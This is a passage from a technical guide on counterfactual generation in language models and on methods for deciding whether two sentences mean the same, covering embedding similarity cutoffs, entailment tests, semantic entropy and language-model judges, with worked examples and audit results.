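Researchers sometimes want to know what would have happened in one particular run, not on average. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with new random draws, it may thank the user for asking instead. That difference might come only from the new draws. Chatzi and colleagues therefore reuse the random numbers from the original run, and in their illustration the model then adds that purple is the colour of lavender.

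Their method gives every possible next token a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number called Gumbel noise. Each noise value is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The token with the highest score becomes the next token. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and noise 0.2, and token B has probability 0.4 and noise 0.3. Each token's score is the natural log of its probability plus its noise, so A scores −0.31, B scores −0.62, and the model writes A. If an edit earlier in the text raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the same noise gives −0.16 and −0.90, and the model writes A again. With new noise, it would write B 30% of the time. If the edit instead makes both probabilities 0.5, the scores become −0.49 and −0.39, and the model switches to B. Among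 all the runs that originally produced A, one in six would switch to B after this edit if the noise were kept, and half would produce B if the noise were redrawn.

Under counterfactual stability, the model keeps its original token unless the edit makes another token more likely relative to it. This does not guarantee a similar text overall, because a single changed token affects everything after it. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everyone she loves. They then changed the name to Maeve and reused the sampling noise. The story stayed the same for several lines, until Maeve reached the island and wished for the return of her lost love. With new noise, the story diverged after a few tokens.

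In a larger test, they replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions. For both models, the continuations were closer to the original wording with reused noise than with new noise. They also had a model invent people for a census and then changed each person's sex. Most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing the medians would have missed this effect.

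Chatzi and colleagues store the random state as the model generates text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to work without a stored state, by randomly sampling noise values that would have led the model to generate the observed text. At each step, the observed token must have the highest score, so the method draws that score first and then draws lower scores for the other tokens. Since many sets of noise values fit the same text, the method can produce several counterfactual versions of it.

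This method has also been used to look for side effects of changes to a model itself. One change was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Sentences that had nothing to do with the Louvre should have stayed the same, but 10–15% of their text changed. Among counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% moved it to Rome and the rest left it in Paris. Other details changed too. One sentence originally said that Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308, but the new version said that Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

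Researchers can also adjust how closely the new text follows the old. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a paper on generating alternative versions of student writing, uses recovered noise to control how similar each version is to the original.

### Objections to shared noise

Noise is attached to individual tokens, and the same token can mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a text game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise from the first scene makes option 2 more likely in the second, even though the original choice was cautious.

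Their alternative carries over a category of meaning instead of the tokens. The researcher identifies the category in the original output, such as caution or a person's profession, and the method makes new outputs in that category more likely. In a test on 250 biographies, the researchers altered a model to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token noise and in 4% with their method. When they changed one token in the openings of Reddit comments, the most likely emotion changed in 32% of cases with token noise and in 2% with their method.

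These results confirm that token noise often fails to preserve meaning. They are weaker evidence for the alternative method, because it is designed to preserve the categories that the test measures. Preserving a category can also hide a real effect. If changing the gender leads a model to write about nurses instead of surgeons, a researcher studying bias needs to see that shift.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that researchers do not need shared noise. They can run the model on the changed text with new random draws, and the resulting interventional distribution is the correct counterfactual distribution. On this view, an observed run shows only what the model wrote after one exact text. Each token depends on all the text before it, so after an edit the model makes every later choice under new conditions, and the original choices provide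 no information about the new ones.

The dispute is over whether the random draw from the original run would carry over to the counterfactual one. Suppose a model chooses among 1,000 answers that are equally likely both before and after an edit. Counterfactual stability requires the model to give its original answer again, whereas on Beckers's account all 1,000 answers remain equally likely. No amount of testing can settle the matter, because different sampling procedures can produce the same frequencies. For example, a model that answers "yes" half the time to each of two prompts could be flipping a coin and saying "yes" on heads for both prompts, or on heads for one and tails for the other. If it said "yes" to one prompt, the same coin flip would give "yes" to the other prompt under the first procedure and "no" under the second.

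Beckers also objects to Gumbel noise in particular, since other kinds of noise satisfy counterfactual stability and give different results. In one example with three possible outcomes, an edit rules out the observed outcome and gives the other two probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Gumbel noise changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, although nothing in the observed run favours either outcome. Beckers shows how a researcher who wants stability can require it directly, without assuming any noise.

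For average effects like the ones in the running example, both approaches give the same expected result, as long as the researcher reuses noise from a random sample of runs, not just from runs that ended in 20. Shared noise can still make the estimate more precise. In the comparison with filler, at best, the answer would change in only 5 of every 100 pairs of rollouts, always towards 19, and the standard error would fall from about 0.07 to about 0.02. The gain would probably be much smaller in a long chain of thought, because the two texts soon diverge and the same noise then applies to unrelated words.

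## Using a cutoff on embedding similarity

Filtering out the resamples that keep the original meaning takes many judgements. A chain of thought with 144 sentences and 100 resamples of each gives 14,400 pairs, so researchers often automate the work with embeddings. They compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and each resample, and count the pair as different in meaning if the similarity is below a fixed cutoff.

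The method is fast and separates unrelated topics well. It is much less reliable at separating a sentence from one that reverses its meaning, which many experiments require.

### How an embedding model learns what is similar

Developers train a sentence-embedding model, or encoder, on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. In contrastive training, the encoder processes a batch of pairs and adjusts its parameters so that each text lies closer to its own partner than to the other texts in the batch. For a text a with partner p, a common measure of error is:

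loss = −ln [ e^(20 cos(a, p)) / Σ e^(20 cos(a, t)) ]

The sum runs over all candidate partners t, including p, and 20 is a common scaling factor. Suppose a has a similarity of 0.8 with p, and of 0.5 and 0.1 with two texts on other topics. The loss is then 0.0025, so training barely changes the encoder, even though an encoder could reach this loss by matching topics alone. If the developers add a negated copy of p to the batch, with a similarity of 0.78, the loss rises to 0.51. Training now pushes the negation away from a. Texts added for this purpose are called hard negatives.

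According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), what counts as similar therefore depends on the training data. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) tested 60 encoders on 1,000 Reddit comments. It altered each comment in six ways, for example by negating it or replacing one word with a synonym.

Encoders trained only on questions and answers scored a sentence and its negation as highly similar, probably because a negated answer still answers the question. All but one very small model trained on paraphrase collections were very sensitive to negation. Chiang and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to contradictory sentences used as hard negatives. A third group was trained on 1.17 billion pairs of many kinds, only 0.24% of which came from entailment data. Most encoders in that group placed a sentence closer to its negation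 than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. A general-purpose encoder can therefore be a worse choice for this task than one with narrower training.

### What the score mixes together

Developers usually test encoders against human ratings of similarity, and those ratings mix topic with meaning. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) describes a common scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two texts score 0 if their topics differ, 0.2 if they share only a topic, 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 1 if they are equivalent. The scale has no clear place for "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic but contradict each other.

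Wording affects the score too. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone et al., 2025) measured the angle between the embeddings of a sentence and several altered versions. With the encoder SBERT, the average angle was 18° for a synonym, 27° for an antonym, 38° for a negation and 43° for a paraphrase. Scrambling the words moved the embedding by only 19°. With another encoder, SimCSE, the angles for paraphrases and negations were almost equal, at 26° and 27°.

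A low cosine similarity does not prove that two embeddings hold different information, because cosine similarity adds up the products of matching entries without learning which combinations of entries matter for a task. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared two embeddings of the same sentence from one model, ELECTRA. The two were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity near zero), yet simple classifiers performed about equally well on grammar and meaning with either.

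### Three ways to set the cutoff

An absolute cutoff is a number that the researcher fixes in advance, often by copying a default. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined nine similarity checks in existing software and found cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95. The same cutoff can mean different things with different encoders. Cao found that for sentence pairs people had rated as very dissimilar, most encoders gave scores mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 family gave scores mostly between 0.6 and 1. With E5, a cutoff of 0.6 would therefore accept nearly all of those pairs as similar.

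To calibrate a cutoff, the researcher tries several values on labelled pairs and keeps the one that agrees best with the labels, which may come from human judges. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024), a paper on reusing stored answers to similar questions, tried values from 0.6 to 0.9 and chose 0.8. *MeanCache* (2024), which has the same purpose, found that 0.78 worked best with one encoder and that the best value varies between encoders.

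The cutoff also depends on the type of text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used the same encoder to detect false statements about US regulations and to detect new material in fiction. Their cutoff, measured in cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), was 0.20 for the regulations and 0.42 for sentence pairs from fiction. Calibration also fails if the scores of matching and non-matching pairs overlap heavily, a finding that *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) attributes to an earlier system, vCache.

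A percentile cutoff requires no labeled data. The researcher ranks all pairs by similarity and classifies a fixed share as different, such as everything below the median. Bogdan and colleagues used the median, which was 0.8. A percentile cutoff adapts to the encoder's scale, but it fixes in advance the share of pairs that count as different. If 100 substitutes are all paraphrases, with similarities between 0.86 and 0.98, a median cutoff still classifies 50 as different. If all 100 differ in meaning, it classifies 50 as the same. Taking the median over a whole collection of sentences lets the share vary from one sentence to another, but half of all pairs still count as different.

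The same effect appears in *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026), which compares similarity scores with a judge's ratings of 505 answers. Across the paper's four groups of answers, 251 fell below the median similarity, and the judge rated 196 of those as correct. A cutoff at the median would label these 196 answers as different, although they were correct and just worded differently.

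### Why a reversal can score higher than a restatement

People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but a faithful restatement may replace almost every word. One measure of shared wording is the Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that appear in both sentences divided by the number that appear in either. The original sentence in the running example is "Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so the answer is 20."

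| Substitute | Jaccard overlap with the original | Relation in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 11/12 = 0.92 | Opposite |
| Correction | 7/19 = 0.37 | Opposite |
| Paraphrase | 3/20 = 0.15 | Same |
| Change of plan | 0 | Different |
| Filler | 0 | Different |

Of the three substitutes, the only one that keeps the original's meaning shares the fewest words with it. An encoder that follows wording closely would rank both contradictions as more similar to the original than the paraphrase is.

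Kersting and colleagues give an example with the encoder SONAR, using a long sentence which states that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. A cutoff of 0.97 would label the near-identical sentence as different and the negation as the same.

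Cao found the same order with newer encoders. People rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Eight of nine encoders placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence, and the ninth gave a tie. This example is worse than average. The negation scored higher than the paired sentence in about 23% of cases among pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1, and in about 52% among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8.

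Embedding similarity is also unreliable for numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 encoders averaged an accuracy of 0.54 on a test of numerical details, where guessing gives 0.5. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 encoders, the similarity of two numbers depended more on their written form than on their values. Neither kind of similarity suits the base-16 problem, where 19 and 20 are close in value but only one is the right answer.

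Some encoders do respond to negation. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) compared inserting "not" with inserting an article such as "the", so that both edits added one word. With one encoder and short Dutch descriptions of skills, the two sets of similarity scores overlapped by only 2%, and the negated texts were further from the originals than the texts with an added article. With another encoder, FastText, the negated texts were closer. The added word could go in front of any word, so many of the test sentences were ungrammatical.

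*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in encoders that match text with images, "not" shifts the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflects this shift poorly. Cao's proposed repair uses a similar idea, giving more weight to the embedding entries that best separate paraphrases from negations and leaving the encoder unchanged.

### An audit that separates wording from meaning

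If every reversal in a test shares many words with the original and every restatement shares few, the test cannot show whether an encoder responds to meaning or to wording. Frias avoided this with a two-by-two design that varied the wording separately from the decision, meaning what the text asserts or tells someone to do. Each original sentence, or anchor, had four partners, one for each combination of same or opposite decision and close or distant wording. Ten anchors for each of two tasks gave 80 pairs. The tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses agree and whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint.

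Frias ran nine encoder configurations, built from seven encoders, and reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, with ties counted as half. For example, if three same-meaning pairs score 0.90, 0.84 and 0.70, and three different-meaning pairs score 0.88, 0.80 and 0.60, the same-meaning pair scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every different-meaning pair scores higher than every same-meaning pair.

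| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Close against distant wording, with the decision held constant | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Same against opposite decision, with wording balanced | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Paraphrase against total reversal at matched close wording, best two encoders | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Distant restatement against close reversal, as people would naturally write them | 0.000 to 0.040 |

All nine configurations detected the difference in wording almost perfectly, but their response to meaning ranged from chance to fairly good. In the natural comparison, the result was exactly zero in 13 of 18 cases, even for encoders that did well when the wording was balanced. A researcher who used only natural pairs would wrongly conclude that these encoders cannot represent a reversal.

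Good separation at one level of overlap is not enough to set a usable cutoff, because the best cutoff differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant pairs. Frias also tested five cutoffs from existing software. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, was 0.525, and the best was 0.700. Guessing would score 0.5.

The audit also covered a check in a working system that was supposed to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. It caught none of the 56 meaning-breaking changes. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", yet the similarity was 0.9608. The check raised an alarm only below 0.60, but every changed instruction scored at least 0.832. It also raised no alarm for the 15 faithful rewrites, so its failure was partly due to a badly placed cutoff. A better cutoff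 would hardly have helped, because none reached a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias chose it using the test data.

Negations gave an AUROC of 0.433 on one set of texts and 0.442 on another, which is close to chance. Two other kinds of change gave lower scores. Changing "must" to "should" gave 0.000 and 0.125, so the weakened instructions nearly always scored higher than faithful rewrites. Changes of quantity or unit gave 0.160 and 0.067.

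Frias then tried to fix the check. With the encoder that had done best in the audit, the check had a balanced accuracy of 0.433 on texts from a separate writing session. A rule combining similarity with Jaccard overlap reached 0.750 on one set of texts but 0.533 on the separate set. An entailment model did no better on the separate set. The next section covers entailment models in more detail.

The audit is small, with ten pairs per cell. A language model generated the pairs, mostly short software or clinical instructions. One person labelled them, and Frias is the only author. The encoder bge's AUROC of 0.900 on reversals, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00, so the exact figures for individual encoders are uncertain. But the gap between the balanced and the natural comparisons is too large to be due to chance.

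### Support and disagreement from other tests

Frias cites a peer-reviewed 2019 article by Blagec and colleagues in *BMC Bioinformatics* that had already found the central pattern. Negated sentences and antonyms scored higher than truly similar sentences with every encoder tested. Those sentences were not matched for overlap, so the result shows how encoders behave on natural pairs rather than what they can represent. Results from Chiang and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, support the finding that the choice of encoder matters greatly.

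In a larger test, encoders did worse than Frias's best ones. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested 19 encoders on 900 English sentence pairs with matched overlap. Most had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. The pairs came from PAWS, a collection in which sentences often use the same words in a different order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Frias's reversals usually changed a word instead, which may be easier for an encoder to detect. On duplicate questions with matched overlap, three of Deng's encoders scored between 0.81 and 0.83. An encoder's result on one kind of difference therefore doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

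*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two large embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM. Both were nearly perfect at separating a paraphrase from a sentence about a different person or thing. They did poorly when the other sentence changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or swapped the roles of two participants.

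Developers can train encoders on such cases, but the gains are uneven. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, added negations, role swaps and spatial reversals as hard negatives. This lowered the similarity of negations and spatial reversals, but did less for role swaps. It also made the encoders worse at finding relevant documents, by 8–9% for three small encoders and 40% for a larger one. That loss matters little to a researcher who only wants to filter substitutes. Deng's result is more worrying for filtering, because encoders trained on PAWS scored 0.87 to 0.93 on PAWS but fell from above 0.81 to between 0.69 and 0.74 on duplicate questions.

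Deng obtained much better results, 0.90 to 0.96, by processing both sentences together in a language model and applying a simple classifier to the model's internal state. The next section covers such methods.

### How the filter changes an average effect

A researcher who wants substitutes with a different meaning keeps the pairs whose similarity is below the cutoff. This filter tends to discard reversals, which share most of their words with the original, and to keep loose restatements.

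Suppose a model resamples the base-16 sentence 100 times. Fifty of the new sentences announce 20 again, 20 of them in nearly the same words and 30 in quite different words. The other 50 consist of 10 negations, 5 corrections and 35 changes of plan. With the effects from the earlier example, the correct average over those 50 is 0.405. Suppose the filter removes the negations, the corrections and the 20 close repetitions. It keeps 30 restatements with no effect and 35 changes of plan with an effect of 0.40:

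(30 × 0 + 35 × 0.40) / 65 = 0.215

With no filter at all, the average would be about 0.20, so the filter has achieved almost nothing.

The other model from the earlier example corrects itself more often. Its 50 alternatives are 5 negations, 35 corrections and 10 changes of plan, and the correct average is 0.565. The same filter gives (30 × 0 + 10 × 0.40) / 40 = 0.10. The sentence has a larger effect in this model than in the first, but the filtered results make it look less than half as large.

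The opposite filter, which keeps pairs above the cutoff as paraphrases, tends to let in reversals of meaning. A stricter cutoff does not solve this, since a reversal can score higher than a true paraphrase. A stricter cutoff can also change the result by removing the rewordings that differ most from the original. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of how medical image models respond to reworded questions, used a cutoff of 0.90 to accept paraphrases. Rewordings that involved negation were the least similar to the originals and changed the answer in 39.4% of cases. *PSF-Med* notes that a stricter cutoff would have excluded more of the cases in which models fail.

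### Testing an encoder before using it

A researcher can find out whether a filter is fit for an experiment by building a small version of Frias's design from the experiment's own sentences. For the running example, with sameness defined by the method and the announced answer, one set could look like this:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Each base-16 digit needs four bits, so the answer is 20." (overlap 0.83) | "Every hexadecimal digit needs four binary digits, which makes 20 in total." (0.15) |
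| Different meaning | "Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so the answer is 21." (0.83) | "Every hexadecimal digit needs four binary digits, so that makes 21." (0.16) |

The overlap is nearly equal within each column, so an encoder that responds only to shared words should score about 0.5 in both. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Write such a set for about 50 original sentences. Include each kind of difference that could occur in the experiment, such as negations, numbers, "must" and "should", and swapped roles. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.11 with ten pairs of each kind and about 0.05 with fifty.
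2. Compute the AUROC of several encoders separately for close and distant wording, and for each kind of difference. Choose the encoder by its weakest relevant result, because a good average can hide a complete failure on numbers.
3. Set the cutoff on these pairs, then test it on pairs that someone else has written. Frias's combined rule looked useful until it met texts from another session.
4. Run the main analysis at several cutoffs and with no filter. For each, report the average effect, the number of substitutes kept, and the two error rates on the test pairs. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) suggests another useful figure, the width of the range of cutoffs that keeps a chosen level of precision.

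If sentence pairs with similar wording need a very different cutoff from pairs with dissimilar wording, no single cutoff will work for both. The researcher can then use embedding similarity only to set aside obviously unrelated pairs, and judge the remaining pairs with a method that compares the two sentences directly.

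## Using entailment models, paraphrase classifiers and language-model judges

An encoder turns each sentence into a vector separately, and the vectors are compared afterwards. Entailment models, paraphrase classifiers and language-model judges process both sentences together, so they can respond to a single "not" or a changed number. They need more compute per pair, and good results on one collection of texts often don't carry over to another.

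### Testing for entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Developers train it on pairs that people have labelled, so it predicts what a reader would infer rather than what follows by strict logic. A general language model can do the same job if the prompt asks for one of these three labels.

To test whether texts A and B have the same meaning, and then to sort many texts into groups, a researcher takes these steps:

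1. Put the context, such as the question that both texts answer, in front of each text.
2. Ask whether A entails B.
3. Ask whether B entails A.
4. Count the texts as the same only if both answers are "entailment".
5. Compare each further text with one member of every existing group. Add it to a group that it matches, or start a new group.

The context matters because "Paris" is not a claim on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

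The best-known use of this test is semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the meaning of its answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to a question, group them by mutual entailment and add up the probabilities within each group. With P(c) as the total for group c:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

In the paper's example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers. It falls to 0.33 if the first two count as one answer, whose combined probability is 0.9.

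*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the measure to find wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Grouping answers by meaning is therefore useful, but an entropy score can rank questions well even if some of the groups are wrong.

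### How accurate the grouping is

Direct checks on short answers gave fairly good results. The test that Kuhn and colleagues used was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another, judged against 300 hand-labelled answers. An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found an accuracy of 94%. Most of the errors were refusals classed as different in meaning when they expressed the same lack of knowledge in different words.

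In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used harder questions, each with several correct answers, and compared the groups of answers with those made by one human annotator. The groupings agreed on 80% to 89% of pairs. When the answers to a question differed in meaning, the best entailment method did only slightly better than the best embedding method, agreeing with the annotator on 85% of pairs compared with 82%.

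Differences in length cause many of the errors. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29. Hoche et al. propose replacing these models with an encoder that processes each answer together with the question. They trained it to place correct answers to a question close together and incorrect ones further away. It improved error detection in 120 of 126 comparisons. But the encoder learned to recognize which fact answers a question, so it may not suit sentences that don't answer one, such as "Let me convert to decimal first."

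Extra details have a similar effect. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes answers that all named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details. Mutual entailment correctly failed, because no answer supported the details invented in the others, and the entropy rose almost to its maximum. Extracting the short answer before the comparison solved the problem. The same project found that a "Question: ... Answer: ..." template lowered the entailment scores even of nearly identical answers. Researchers should therefore test how they format the context.

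An entailment model made the opposite error on program code in *Functional Entropy* (2026). It put every response into a single group for over 80% of the Python and SQL prompts, although many of the programs did different things.

### Where the test is stricter than a paraphrase judgement

In the running example, "So the answer is 20" follows from the original sentence, but the original doesn't follow from it because it leaves out the number of bits per digit. Mutual entailment therefore labels the two as different. That difference is spurious if the experiment measures the effect of announcing 20. Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch found the same mismatch between mutual entailment and people's judgements of paraphrase.

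Farquhar and his co-authors ran into this problem with a question about when a television service was launched. Some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998", and the test treated them as different although the exact day probably did not matter. For claims in biographies, they used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would accept "So the answer is 20" as a match for the original sentence, but it would also accept "The answer is more than 15", which has a different meaning.

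Most of these cases depend on the distinction between "entailment" and "neutral", which people find hard to draw. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) cites evidence that annotators agree much less on neutral pairs than on entailments and contradictions.

### When similar texts form a chain

Comparing a new text with only one member of each group saves time, but it assumes that sameness is transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Strict entailment has this property. The verdicts of a model that tolerates small differences may not. Take three possible sentences for the base-16 problem:

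1. "The answer is 20."
2. "The answer is 20 if every digit takes four bits."
3. "The answer is 20 only if every digit takes four bits, so let me check the first one."

A tolerant judge might match sentence 1 with 2 and sentence 2 with 3, but not 1 with 3, because one settles on an answer and the other starts a check that could lead to 19. The groups then depend on the rule for joining sentences and the order in which they are processed.

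| Rule for joining a group | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 2, 1, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match its first member | {1, 2} {3} | {1, 2, 3} | {2, 3} {1} |
| Match any member | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Match every member | {1, 2} {3} | {1, 2} {3} | {2, 3} {1} |

Farquhar and his co-authors compare each text with the first member of each group. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that process images and text, puts two texts in the same group if a chain of matching pairs connects them. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the range of claims that models make, adds a claim to a group if it matches any member, then splits the larger groups with a second algorithm.

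Researchers who only need to know whether each substitute differs in meaning from the original can avoid the problem by comparing each one directly with the original. For 100 substitutes, this takes 200 entailment checks, two per substitute, while comparing every pair of substitutes in both directions takes 9,900. Researchers need to group substitutes by meaning only if they want to know how often each meaning occurs, for example to set the weights in an average.

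### Failure on new texts

Frias tried an entailment model in place of the similarity check that had missed every altered instruction. The model reached an AUROC of 0.831 on the pairs used during development, but only 0.533 on 40 pairs from a separate writing session, where guessing would give 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have had some value on the new pairs, but the result gives no good reason to rely on it. It may have failed partly because most of the texts were instructions, such as one to withhold a study drug, and an instruction is neither true nor false.

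Researchers have known about the same problem in paraphrase classifiers for longer. Developers train these classifiers on pairs of texts labelled "paraphrase" or "not a paraphrase". In one popular collection of over 400,000 question pairs, those with many words in common are usually paraphrases, so a classifier can do well on it by measuring shared words.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a test, *PAWS*, that removes this shortcut. They produced 108,463 pairs with high word overlap by swapping words within sentences and by translating sentences into another language and back, and people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" share every word but describe opposite journeys. The best classifiers of the time scored below 40%, and adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised this to 85%. In *Increasing Robustness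 to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), BERT, a widely used language model of that period, scored 91.3% on ordinary question pairs and 32.2% on PAWS questions. Random guessing would score 50%, so BERT was probably labelling most pairs with shared words as paraphrases.

Those scores are for models from 2019. Deng's results with a language model's internal state showed that swapped words are no longer a severe obstacle for methods that compare sentences jointly. But Deng also found, using specially trained encoders, that training on one kind of difference does not guarantee that an encoder will detect another.

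### Writing instructions for a judge

A language-model judge is a general model that receives two texts and a prompt asking whether they mean the same thing. Its advantage over an entailment model is that the researcher can state the criterion. Published prompts use very different criteria. *VISTA* instructs the judge to "ignore differences in wording or detail level". *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting factual errors, gives the judge worked examples, including one in which "She bought a car yesterday" does not match "She bought a red car yesterday". A judge using the *VISTA* prompt would probably treat those two sentences as equivalent.

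Worked examples can clarify a criterion or make it less clear. *FactCorrector* gives another example that accepts "A cat is lying on a mat" in place of "The cat is sleeping on the mat", although a cat can lie on a mat awake. A judge that learns from both examples must infer why the colour matters but whether the cat is asleep does not.

A prompt for the running example could read:

> You will see a maths problem, the beginning of a solution and two candidates for its next sentence. Count the candidates as the same if they use the same method and either both state the same answer or neither states one. Count them as different if they differ in a number, a negation or the method. Ignore differences in wording, tone and length. Reply "same", "different" or "unclear".

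The judge's prompt contains the criterion, the context and the differences to ignore. Like any other labeller, the judge should not see the rollouts. Sameness does not depend on which sentence comes first, so running each pair in both orders is an extra check that takes little compute.

### Checking a judge against people

Simple agreement is a poor measure of a judge when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge each accept 90% of a set of edits. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

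κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, observed agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.44. If each rater accepted only half of the edits and observed agreement stayed at 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026) turn chains of thought into graphs and have a language model rewrite one reasoning step at a time. To check these counterfactual edits, one author took a random sample of 50 and assessed whether each new step was plausible but factually distinct from the original. A judge model then assessed the same 50, and its agreement with the author was a kappa of 0.81.

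That is strong agreement from a small sample. If about half of the edits were acceptable, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.65 to 0.97, and it would be wider if nearly all were acceptable. Revalor and colleagues conclude that the edits are reliable, but kappa supports a narrower conclusion, that the judge can stand in for this author. Kappa could be high even if both rejected many of the edits. The share of edits that both accepted would show how reliable the edits are. The criterion also combines plausibility with difference in meaning, so kappa doesn't measure how well the judge detects a difference in meaning by itself.

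Other recent tests vary widely:

| Test | Material | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) | 100 lists of five responses, scored by how well they agree in meaning | Same score for 66% of lists; weighted kappa 0.79 |
| *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) | 60 pairs of reasoning texts in English and Chinese | Correlation 0.235, which could be due to chance |

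The weighted kappa in the first test counts near misses as partial agreement, so it can be high even though a third of the scores differ. It is not comparable with the 0.81 above.

The second test is closer to the study of reasoning, and its result is worse. The judge, GPT-5.6, had the same instructions as the human annotators but never used the label "substantially different". In one pair, where one text eliminated every option and the other identified the answer directly, all the annotators labelled the texts substantially different, but the judge labelled them the same. Long texts that reach the same answer may be harder to compare than single sentences, so a judge that works on short answers needs to be tested again before it is used to compare whole arguments.

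The human labels used to check a judge also matter. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) warns its judge about negation and checks it against human ratings of sentence similarity, counting any pair rated at least 4 out of 5 as the same. Such pairs can have minor differences, possibly including a change from "must" to "should". A better check uses pairs from the experiment, includes every kind of difference that could occur, and reports missed and spurious differences separately.

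### Admitting only edits that change one claim

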